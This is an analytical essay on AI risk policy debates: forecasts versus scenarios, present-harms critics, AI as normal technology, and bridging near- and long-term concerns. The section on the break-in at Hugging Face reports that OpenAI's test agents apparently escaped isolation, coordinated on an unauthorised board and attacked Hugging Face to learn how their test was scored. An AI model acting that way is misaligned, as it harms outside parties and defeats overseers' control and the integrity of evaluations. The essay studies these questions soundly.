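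The journalist Dylan Matthews infers that the disagreement can't be due to a lack of information or of contact with the other side, since both groups got plenty of each. That seems right for these participants. But FRI chose them because they disagreed sharply, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how divided experts are in general. Profession and opinion also overlapped almost completely. The sceptics may be right because superforecasters are good at forecasting, or wrong because they don't know enough about AI, and the study can't show which. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the exercise as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

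The result is a problem for forecasters who hope that structured discussion will produce agreement about long-range risks, and it gives some support to the scenario planners' view that the parties can't agree on probabilities. Still, the participants could agree on questions that will have answers by 2030, and a government can track those questions without knowing who is right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since put this kind of question to its standing panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a round in which FRI asked for near-term predictions about AI companies and research, because some experts expect AI to cause an explosion in capabilities by improving itself.

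### Forecasts as a source of scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues propose combining forecasts with scenario planning. Planners would use forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for instead of asking when AGI will arrive. They would choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation, even if other scenarios are more likely.

Forecasts can help narrow the uncertainty because each date depends on a view of how AI works. Sarma and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to three questions: whether larger versions of today's systems will be enough for AGI, how quickly AGI would spread through the economy, and how quickly AI would improve once it could do AI research. People who expect fast results on all three put AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think AGI needs new methods give dates from the 2030s to the 2050s or later.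 Economic sceptics may accept an early date for AGI but expect the economy to change much more slowly, in the 2040s or after. Planners can start a scenario from each combination of answers and watch for evidence on each question.

They also want forecasts to address policy choices. An official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance doesn't learn whether a policy would change that figure. Asking how the forecast would differ with and without, say, a treaty on AI chips would be more useful. This would fill a gap in the British scenarios, which leave out any UK policy response. Such forecasts are hard to score, however, because the government will either sign the treaty or not, and nobody will observe what would have happened otherwise.

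Planners can connect forecasts to a plan by choosing triggers, which are events that would lead them to change it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind slow scenarios if AI completes multi-week software projects or substantially automates more than half of AI research. They would have planners base each policy on the relevant evidence, adding security measures in response to new capabilities and helping workers once job losses are observed.

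Both triggers for slow scenarios are hard to observe. Two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours, five times the longest horizon METR considers reliable with its current tasks. AI companies hold the best data on automated research, and they have reasons to emphasise how much their systems contribute. A government that wanted to use these triggers would first need longer tests and some access to company records. Sarma and colleagues recommend investing in both.

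AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests whose designers expected them to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues conclude that indicators should support continuing assessment without committing a government to a particular response. Their triggers are therefore weaker than the ones scenario planners usually have in mind. The retraining department in the earlier example agreed beforehand to move money into income support if fewer trainees found work. Under Sarma and colleagues' approach, it would agree only to reconsider, which allows for judgement but also for delay. Governments could reasonably use firm triggers for measures that are easy to reverse and decide on the rest when a trigger is met.

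The proposal settles much of the dispute between forecasters and scenario planners. Planners need some forecasting to judge which scenarios are plausible, and forecasters can stop defending exact dates, which Sarma and colleagues rate among the least robust signals. The two methods also complement each other when deciding which forecasts to commission. FRI's value of information measures how much the answer to a question would change somebody's beliefs, whereas a government needs to know whether it would change a decision. Scenario planners can calculate the probabilities at which the best policy changes, as with the 2.4 and 47 percent limits, and forecasters can look for indicators that might move an estimate past one of those limits.

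The compromise depends on having enough time between the trigger and the event. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AGI arrives within a few years, governments may have to make the most important decisions before the evidence is available, and many of the paper's recommended preparations wouldn't be ready. If a verification system for data centres takes five years to build and the trigger for building it comes two years before the danger, the system will be finished three years too late. In that case, the government has to decide now whether a short timeline is likely enough to justify the cost, and its advisers may disagree about that as much as FRI's two groups did.

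## The argument that present harms should come first

Some critics think governments and researchers already spend too much time debating how likely distant dangers are. Courts, employers and police forces use AI systems that make harmful mistakes, and the people affected can be identified without a forecast. These critics want governments to deal with such harms first, and many of them believe that warnings about superintelligence or extinction make that harder.

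### From the White House workshops to the "pause" letter

Crawford and Calo (2016) made an early version of the argument in *Nature*, after helping to organise four White House workshops on AI. They thought the workshops had shown that researchers had no agreed method for measuring how automated systems affected people over time, even though hospitals and courts were already relying on such systems.

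Ordinary testing can miss such effects. In one of their examples, a program for predicting complications from pneumonia recommended sending home patients with asthma, who are at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its records as people who had needed further care, and the program treated them as low-risk. Checking the program only against those records wouldn't reveal the mistake. Chicago police used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting, and a study found that it made officers more likely to target certain people but didn't reduce crime. The news organisation ProPublica found that software for predicting whether defendants would reoffend wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones.

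Crawford and Calo acknowledged that AI might also help to reduce human prejudice. They wanted researchers to study a system's effects on everyone involved, from its design to its regulation, and asked governments, foundations and companies to pay for much more of this work. They complained that thought experiments had dominated public debate, including both the fear of a superintelligent machine and the puzzle of whom a driverless car should hit if it can't avoid everyone. That puzzle offers little help in deciding how safe such cars should be or whether to invest in public transport instead. So they were objecting to hypothetical cases in general, including near-term ones. They gave no figures to show that such cases were drawing researchers away from deployed systems.

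The argument became much more prominent in 2023. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models, whose authors strongly objected. Their reply, published three days later by DAIR (2023), a research institute one of them had founded, lists three harms already under way: companies exploit workers and take data without permission, synthetic media spread prejudice and pollute public information, and a few people gain ever more power. They claimed that the letter addressed none of these harms, which slightly overstated the case, since the letter called for watermarks on synthetic media, an idea they supported.

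Their deeper objection was that talk of "powerful digital minds" obscures responsibility by making it sound as if machines act on their own, when people build them, sell them and decide where to use them. They therefore wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted a say for people harmed by AI, such as migrants whom governments monitor at borders and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's output. Co-author Margaret Mitchell described ignoring active harms as "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

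In June the editors of *Nature* took the same side. Price (2024) reports in a critical reply, *Big bang, low bar*, that they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

### Hype and ideology

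In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024), Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and the linguist Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software among the harms AI already causes. They argue that AI companies use reports about imaginary scenarios to misdirect regulators. Their main example is the voluntary commitments that company executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless.

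They also dismiss much company research as junk science because outsiders can't check it. That complaint is reasonable, because if a company won't reveal its training data, nobody else can tell whether its model solved a new problem or had already seen the answer. Their claim that language models cannot reason is a riskier basis for an argument, as models have improved a great deal since 2024. The case for dealing with present harms doesn't need that claim, since a wrongful arrest is equally bad whether or not the software behind it can reason.

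Hanna and Bender extended the argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. Wink's *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the "current harms"* (2026) summarises their argument as saying that people who promise abundance and people who predict catastrophe both overestimate the technology. Bender still held this view in 2026. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she told *National Geographic* that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". In May, the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reported that she had told the BBC that companies' warnings distract from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

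Timnit Gebru, another co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why companies want to build AGI at all. In the paper presented on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the goal to a group of ideologies with roots in Anglo-American eugenics and argue that its supporters use the language of safety to evade accountability. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that the group consists of seven ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

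This history doesn't refute longtermism, because the argument about the number of future lives could be sound whatever its origins. But if the people who build AGI and the people who assess its dangers share the same beliefs, outsiders have a good reason to want independent assessors. Gebru and Torres also give practical advice that doesn't depend on this history. They want developers to build systems for well-defined tasks, because engineers can test such a system against a specification, and nobody can write one for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Many people who fear extinction would accept that advice.

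AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy organisation, makes a more moderate version of the argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take both current and long-term risks seriously. They argue that extreme positions that cast AI as humanity's saviour or its destroyer rest on weak analysis and undermine effective regulation.

### Four separate claims

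The critics tend to make four claims together, though each needs its own support: that there is better evidence for present harms, that these harms fall on people with little power, that talk of distant risks suits companies, and that such talk crowds out work on present harms.

The claim about evidence is largely correct. ProPublica could count false flags because the software had already scored real defendants, but there is no such record for human extinction. Good evidence for a harm doesn't show that it is larger than a less well-documented one. Money spent on the well-documented harm is more likely to achieve something, though, because people can check whether a remedy works.

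The claim about power is moral as well as factual. Crawford and Calo point out that wealthy investors have a right to understand the financial decisions that people and algorithms make for them, while low-income loan applicants often never learn why a lender rejected them. A longtermist could correctly reply that future people have even less power, since they can't vote, sue or complain. But the rejected applicant has a further claim, because an identifiable company may be wronging her now, and a duty to stop wronging someone is usually stronger than a duty to benefit someone else.

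A company that describes its product as dangerously powerful also makes it sound valuable, so its warnings deserve some suspicion. But such warnings could still be true, and not everyone who gives them has something to sell. Price mentions Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley. The pause letter also asked companies to stop training their largest models, which would have cost them money.

Critics argue that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms. This is a claim about cause and effect, and without it they have much less reason to want others to stop talking about extinction.

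### Five channels

Critics describe at least five ways in which crowding out could happen, and some of them could be real while others are not.

| Channel | What would happen | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Extinction makes biased software seem trivial | Concern about present harms falls after news about extinction |
| Money | Funders choose hypothetical dangers over deployed systems | Grants for present harms shrink as grants for distant risks grow |
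| Researchers' time | Scientists who could study deployed systems study superintelligence | Researchers move from one subject to the other |
| Legislative agendas | Hearings on catastrophe use up time for laws on discrimination or surveillance | Bills on present harms stall when legislators take up distant risks |
| Political cover | Companies discuss extinction to avoid rules on current products | Companies use distant risks to resist or weaken such rules |

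The argument about attention depends partly on contrast. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that misinformation and lost privacy seem inconsequential beside human annihilation. These harms could seem so even if newspapers printed as many articles about privacy as before. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, also suggest a commercial reason, which is that realistic stories about everyday AI attract less advertising revenue because they are less sensational. They interviewed 25 scholars in summer 2020 and conclude that the dominant stories, both hopeful and frightening, distract and mislead the public. But they acknowledge that they studied the scholars' beliefs about these stories and did not measure the public's reaction.

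Work on present harms can receive a smaller share of funding without receiving less money. Suppose funders spend $80 million on present harms and $20 million on distant risks, and a new donor then gives $100 million for work on distant risks. The share for present harms falls from 80 to 40 percent, but researchers in that area still have $80 million. The donation crowds out their work only if the donor would otherwise have funded it, or if other funders follow the donor and move their money.

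Similarly, work on superintelligence may not always take researchers away from present harms. Crawford and Calo want lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists to study deployed systems, and a mathematician who works on superintelligence might not have studied them anyway. Computer scientists who can audit a model are more likely to have to choose between the two subjects.

Legislative time is harder to expand, because a committee has only so many days. But a crisis over distant risks might persuade legislators to spend more of those days on AI. Political cover, unlike all the other channels, does not depend on a shortage. A company could look responsible by making a promise about extinction even if legislators had unlimited time. Hanna and Bender's example of the 2023 commitments fits this pattern, but it would be stronger if they showed that the commitments replaced binding rules that would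 otherwise have passed.

### AI as normal technology

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policies designed to contain a superintelligence could leave society less able to cope with the AI it will probably have. This could be true even if work on distant risks took no attention or money from anything else.

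"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will transform society as electricity did, but over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and people then have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Safety concerns also slow adoption. The software company Epic developed a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly identifying cases that doctors had already found.

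Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could reveal whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a speculative risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. An estimated 10 percent risk of nuclear war within a decade isn't speculative in this sense, because more observation probably won't settle the question. A speculative risk can still deserve a great deal of research, since research could show whether the risk is real.

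Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk from misalignment may be zero because organisations test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them as quickly as possible, its owners would shut it down long before giving it control of a factory. This is reassuring about crude misunderstandings, but less so about a system that behaves well only while people are watching, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as an engineering problem, or about one that could break into other computers during testing, before anyone had decided to trust it.

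They mainly criticize nonproliferation, the use of measures such as licences, export controls or bans on open models to limit who can obtain powerful AI. If only a few companies may build advanced models, those companies gain power, fewer outside researchers can examine the models, and a flaw in one model can affect every product that relies on it. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

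They recommend resilience instead, meaning preparation to limit damage. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to detect whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they would put more effort into email filters, secure browsers and staff training. These defences also work against human criminals.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups, three of which they expect to help whatever happens to AI. These include support for a free press, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth group includes open models and wide access to AI for defenders, which they acknowledge could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would adopt these measures cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. This part of the programme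 therefore isn't what scenario planners call a robust policy. Licensing isn't robust either, because it could do harm if superintelligence never arrives.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, rejects most of the factual premises. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of the essay's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI systems without giving them the right goals. If the AI Futures Project is right about speed, new defences may come too late.

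The essay gives little support to companies that want no regulation at all. A review on the legal website Jotwell points out that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation, job losses or environmental damage. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that if AI is normal technology, entrenched discrimination, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than a machine takeover.

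The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) develops the policy argument. It responds to a writer who agreed that AI's economic effects look normal so far but thought dangers in cybersecurity and biology justified restrictions on what companies may release. The education researcher Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes its three marks of an extraordinary intervention: such measures tend to restrict people because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, they limit the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, and they bypass normal processes of government. The first mark also covers much ordinary regulation, such as a requirement to test a medical device before selling it, so the distinction between ordinary and extraordinary measures depends mostly on the other two.

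The new essay also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, quotes the essay's description of "getting our policy act together" as hard but important. If governments won't pay for better defences, the practical alternative to restricting AI may be doing very little.

### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the critics have overlooked a basic rule of risk management. The more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price first replied to the *Nature* editorial within weeks, in Price and Connelly (2023), *Nature and the Machines*, and later gave the rule a slogan, "big bang, low bar".

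A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and a precaution that costs *C* would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking in expectation if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, if

*p* > *C*/*L*

As *L* grows, the required probability falls. Emergency departments follow this reasoning when they treat many patients with chest pain as possible heart attacks, knowing that most of them are not having one.

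Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. As a crude guide, Price suggests that a danger to the whole species would be unacceptable if it were riskier than commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights.

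The rule produces absurd results if applied literally. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing seven people is an expected loss of 0.00007 lives. To keep the expected loss that low when eight billion lives are at stake, the probability of disaster would have to be below about one in 114 trillion, and nobody could show that a new technology was that safe. This is the problem of tiny probabilities that also troubles longtermists. Price accepts that the worry is fair in general but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

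His critics can answer that those probabilities are unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as with car accidents, or a precise model, as with poker, and that AI risk has neither. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* accepts near-term forecasts but argues that the unknowns grow so quickly over time that planning around longer-term forecasts is impractical. Price replies that risk managers often have to use rough, contested judgements because doing nothing is also a choice.

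Price has the better argument on whether to take the danger seriously. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, 12,000 times Price's aviation figure. Someone who thinks such estimates are worthless can't use them to show that the danger is small enough to ignore.

The rule is much less helpful for choosing a policy. Funding research into a danger costs little and restricts nobody, but a licensing law limits people's freedom and, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, might make the danger worse. In that case even a high probability of disaster wouldn't justify the law. Price himself mentions criminal courts, where the prosecution bears the burden of proof because wrongful convictions are so harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that governments must justify limits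 on freedom in terms that people with different beliefs can't reasonably reject.

### The reverse charge

Attention to present harms could also delay preparation for larger ones. Price warns that concentrating on either kind of risk alone would be like tying one hand behind our back. *Radical Optionality* argues more generally that governments are tempted to delay when they are uncertain, and that delay has its own risks, especially when regulatory institutions were built for slower technologies.

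Attention to present harms can also hinder work on future risks through the same five channels. Legislators who spend a session on deepfakes have less time for the security of AI laboratories, and a company might publish reports on bias to look responsible while it hurries to build a more dangerous system. A rule that governments should act only on demonstrated harms would be a particular problem for preparations that take years, such as developing equipment to inspect data centres.

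The charge that present harms distract from future risks needs the same kind of evidence as the reverse charge. Its supporters would have to show that concern about discrimination or deepfakes delayed some precaution, rather than indifference, cost or company lobbying. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) warn of extinction but maintain that people should talk about present harms too. Some measures address both. Duties to report serious incidents, for example, would help people whom AI has already harmed and might also reveal early signs of a more dangerous failure.

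## The argument against dividing AI concerns by time

Some researchers think that AI concerns often overlap, and that sorting them into "near-term" and "long-term" hides this. For example, a duty to report serious AI incidents could help a job applicant whom a faulty program rejected, and could also warn a government about a system that its makers can't control. These researchers accept that people have different priorities, but think the two labels describe those priorities badly and turn possible allies into opponents.

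### Four dimensions

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) compared how researchers define "near-term" and "long-term" and found the definitions inconsistent. One guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today". It defined long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is far more advanced. Mass surveillance fits both definitions, since governments already use AI for it and better systems would make it more thorough.

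Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions that the labels mix together.

- Capabilities: whether the concern involves today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether it involves immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- Certainty: whether people understand the problem fairly well or have to speculate about it.
- Extremity: whether effects of every size matter, or mainly those that could be very large.

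Each dimension is a spectrum. Even if each had only two settings, they would combine into 16 kinds of concern, and the usual labels describe two of them. The table applies the dimensions to two cases.

| Dimension | Biased hiring software | A permanent autocracy supported by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's systems | Anything from today's surveillance tools to superintelligent AI |
| Impacts | Immediate for the applicant, perhaps lasting for her social group | Could begin within years and continue for centuries or longer |
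| Certainty | High that it happens, lower on its combined effects | Low |
| Extremity | Modest in each case, large across millions of applicants | Very high |

The two cases differ clearly in how certain and how extreme they are, but much less clearly in time. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality. If biased software kept a group out of well-paid professions for a generation, its members' children would start with less money and fewer contacts, even after someone fixed the software.

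The autocracy example also shows a weakness in the scheme, which doesn't separate when an effect starts from how long it lasts. A dictatorship that took power in 2030 and never fell would have both an immediate impact and an extremely distant one. A minister mainly needs to know when it might start, while a longtermist mainly cares how long it would last.

Confusing the dimensions can lead people to answer arguments that nobody made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon, and so didn't regard it as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's warning never depended on superhuman AI being close. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger now.

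Clearer terms won't remove every disagreement. Someone who thinks society should help the worst-off first has a reason to work on unfair algorithms, regardless of where other dangers fall on the four dimensions. Loi and colleagues don't dismiss long-term risks, but they want the debate to focus on accountability instead of AGI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A concern can also move along these dimensions. In 2020, most people who worried about humans losing control of AI had advanced future systems in mind, and their critics called the danger speculative. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, an attacker broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that the attacker was probably a group of its own AI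 agents, which it was testing for hacking ability.

METR (August 2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR counted about 700 agents that joined the attack. The main purpose seemed to METR to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

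The break-in was a present harm on three of the four dimensions, because it involved existing systems, its effects were immediate, and both OpenAI and METR have documented it. Because the harm happened during a test, it also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance that organisations will notice bad behaviour in minor tests before they trust a system with anything important.

But the incident is weak evidence about extinction. To wipe out humanity, AI systems would have to defeat determined efforts to stop them, whereas OpenAI moved to contain these agents once it identified them. The agents had a narrow aim and were taking part in a hacking test, so the incident doesn't show how often agents would attack outsiders during ordinary office work. The break-in also doesn't settle whether an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, a question that both sides in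 the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration considered very important.

How much the incident should change someone's estimate depends on how much more likely it was in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. If it was twice as likely, a sceptic who gave catastrophe a 0.12 percent chance should raise the figure to 0.24 percent, and a concerned expert who gave it 20 percent should raise it to 33 percent. After learning from the same event, they would still disagree about as much as before.

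The incident is even less informative about the far future. It had no effect that will obviously outlast the decade, and it isn't evidence of how many people will live in later centuries or how much their lives should count today.

People who fear an AI takeover call the break-in a loss of control. Critics such as those at DAIR, who object to talk of machines acting on their own, can call it a failure by the company that built the agents, designed the test and didn't isolate it properly. Both descriptions can be true, and either is a reason for outsiders to inspect how companies run such tests.

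Harms that people called near-term have lasted. Crawford and Calo wrote about unfair court software in 2016, and critics were still listing wrongful arrests among AI's harms in 2024.

### Early decisions that limit later ones

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the split between the near-term and long-term camps a mistake because it hides the connections between their concerns. One connection is path dependence, in which an early choice makes later alternatives more expensive or harder to reach. In a passage that Price quotes, they warn that future decisions "might be heavily constrained by decisions made now".

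Suppose a city installs cameras with face recognition to look for missing children. Twenty years later, a government that wants to track its opponents will find the cameras, the database and the trained staff already in place. People worried about privacy and people worried about a permanent dictatorship would have had the same reason to demand limits at the start.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply this reasoning to policy. They argue that AI policy is still flexible because it is new, but that public perceptions and the interests of those involved will become harder to change. If governments come to see AI mainly as an arms race, for instance, cooperation on any AI problem may become more difficult.

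Path dependence is a good reason to ask which present choices will be hard to reverse, but many won't be. An employer can replace a hiring program in a few weeks, and the effects of most decisions fade long before they reach what longtermists call the far future. Path dependence also counts against hasty regulation. If a badly designed law gives large companies an advantage, they will have the money and the motive to defend it. Stix and Maas prefer rules that deal with specific problems and would remain useful whether or not AI becomes much more capable.

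### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

The most ambitious argument against the division is that ordinary harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this path with the usual account, which she calls decisive, where the catastrophe happens suddenly. For example, a superintelligent system told to make paperclips might seize the world's factories.

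In the accumulative account, many smaller harms interact over the years and weaken the institutions that help a society recover. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission seems trivial on its own.

In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. People can't tell real news from fake, and governments respond to resistance with more surveillance, which reduces trust further. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and divisive disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts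 grow into larger wars.

Some invented numbers show why the interaction matters. Suppose a major blackout leads to collapse only if five safeguards fail: grid repairs, banks, trusted news, effective government and peace with neighbouring countries. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, all five will fail in one in 100,000 blackouts. If years of smaller harms raise each chance to 50 percent, all five will fail in one in 32. Weakening a single safeguard this much increases the danger fivefold, but weakening all five increases it about 3,000-fold. Restoring any one of them to 10 percent would then cut the danger by four-fifths.

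Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows how far a shock can travel, but societies recovered from it, partly because scientists and companies in different countries could work together. Her scenario gives a better account of how a collapse might start than of why it would be permanent. This gap matters to longtermists because, if humanity would otherwise last a million years, a dark age of 1,000 years would take up only 0.1 percent of that time.

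She also gives no probability for the accumulative account. She sees no inherent reason to consider it less plausible than the decisive one, but that is not evidence that it is likely, and she calls for computer simulations to test it. She does not claim that every social harm could contribute to a catastrophe. Critics who put present harms first may still not welcome the argument, because it can suggest that discrimination matters mainly when it endangers civilisation, although a rejected applicant has a complaint whether or not it does.

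The two kinds of catastrophe call for different institutions. Kasirzadeh recommends central international control for the sudden kind, as with nuclear weapons. For the accumulating kind she wants a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

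Stix and Maas suggest that the two camps could cooperate without settling their dispute. They borrow an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do and leave open why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. Such an agreement makes sense if the problem is urgent and the dispute is unlikely to end soon.

They propose four subjects for cooperation: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and tools that companies or governments use to steer people's behaviour. Critics of surveillance already oppose such tools because they reduce people's freedom. Longtermists can oppose them because a future regime might use them to preserve its values for ever.

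Stix and Maas support their case with three historical examples. In 1975, scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California and set shared safety standards for recombinant DNA, which helped start an informed public debate. Experts who opposed anti-missile systems kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, had a public quarrel in 2003 that reduced the field to a caricature. Three selected examples can't show that unity made the difference, and the two governments had their own strategic reasons to sign the treaty.

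They acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement without shared reasons may break down when a new question comes up, or end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result would be agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. They therefore want agreements on definite measures, such as a certificate that requires specified safety tests.

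Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, want the two sides to discuss the risks themselves, using ordinary risk-management methods. They place each risk on a matrix by likelihood and impact. In their tentative version, human extinction is unlikely but would have a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely and has a lower overall impact. Responses should be proportionate to each risk and fit together. A chemical company, for example, can guard against spills this year while preparing for a time when its whole business model may fail.

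The matrix makes disagreements easier to see but doesn't show how to divide a budget. If an existential catastrophe killed all eight billion people, even the median sceptic's estimate of a 0.12 percent chance would mean an expected 9.6 million deaths. People who trust that calculation will want to spend a great deal on prevention, while those who think the 0.12 percent is a guess will object to using it at all.

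Sætra and Danaher recognise that some critics consider the method political, because whoever decides which risks to list also decides whose worries count. Sætra and Danaher doubt that people who trace longtermism to eugenics would agree to fill in a matrix with longtermists. They see a slim chance that even these critics would cooperate on algorithm audits or a ban on military uses of AI, which suggests joint policies may be easier to achieve than a joint assessment of risk.

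### Six policies

Sarma and colleagues offer another way to sort policies, by how much their value depends on when transformative AI arrives. Some investments are useful whether it comes in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technology. These include technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on a particular timeline. Strict safety rules in the next few years make the most sense if timelines are short, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if they are long. This distinction is useful because current estimates run from the late 2020s to 2050 and beyond.

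Job loss also doesn't fit neatly into the usual division by time. It counts as a near-term concern, but the decision to wait before offering support depends on a forecast. Sarma and colleagues would begin support once job losses appear, but they point out that governments need years to set up better unemployment insurance and retraining. Governments therefore have to start that work before anyone knows how many people will need it.

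The next table applies the test to six policies. It shows the support that each position's reasons imply, though people who hold the position may disagree.

| Policy | Far future first | Scenario planners | Forecasters | Present harms first | Dependence on timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | For, to find dangerous abilities | For | For, as a source of data | For, to find effects on people | Low |
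| Incident reporting | For | For, as a source of triggers | For, to check forecasts | For | Low |
| Liability | Partly for | Varies by scenario | No particular view | For | Moderate |
| Discrimination law | Weakly for | For | No particular view | Strongly for | Low |
| Limits on computing power | Often for | In reserve | For, if a take-off is likely enough | Often against | High |
| Development pause | Often for | In reserve | For, if a take-off is likely enough | Divided | High |

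Audits have the widest support, but their supporters want different kinds. To check hiring software for bias, auditors need records of real applicants, so much of their work happens after employers start using it. They should also publish the results so that rejected applicants can use them. Sarma and colleagues want tests for dangerous abilities before release. These tests require access to companies' most advanced models, and governments may have to keep some results secret. If a bias audit cost $100,000 and a test for dangerous abilities cost $1 million, a regulator with $10 million could pay for 100 of the first or 10 of the second. Price thinks limited resources are a reason to handle both kinds of risk together and avoid inefficient specialisation, but statisticians who can detect bias may know little about hacking.

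Incident reporting needs less compromise if the law defines an incident broadly. A law that covered only injuries to people might miss the attack on Hugging Face, while one that covered only loss of control would miss a hospital program that wrongly sent patients home. A single law could cover both, though reading the reports would require a larger staff. The law should put duties on AI companies as well as victims, because Hugging Face could report that someone had attacked it before OpenAI identified its own agents as the probable source.

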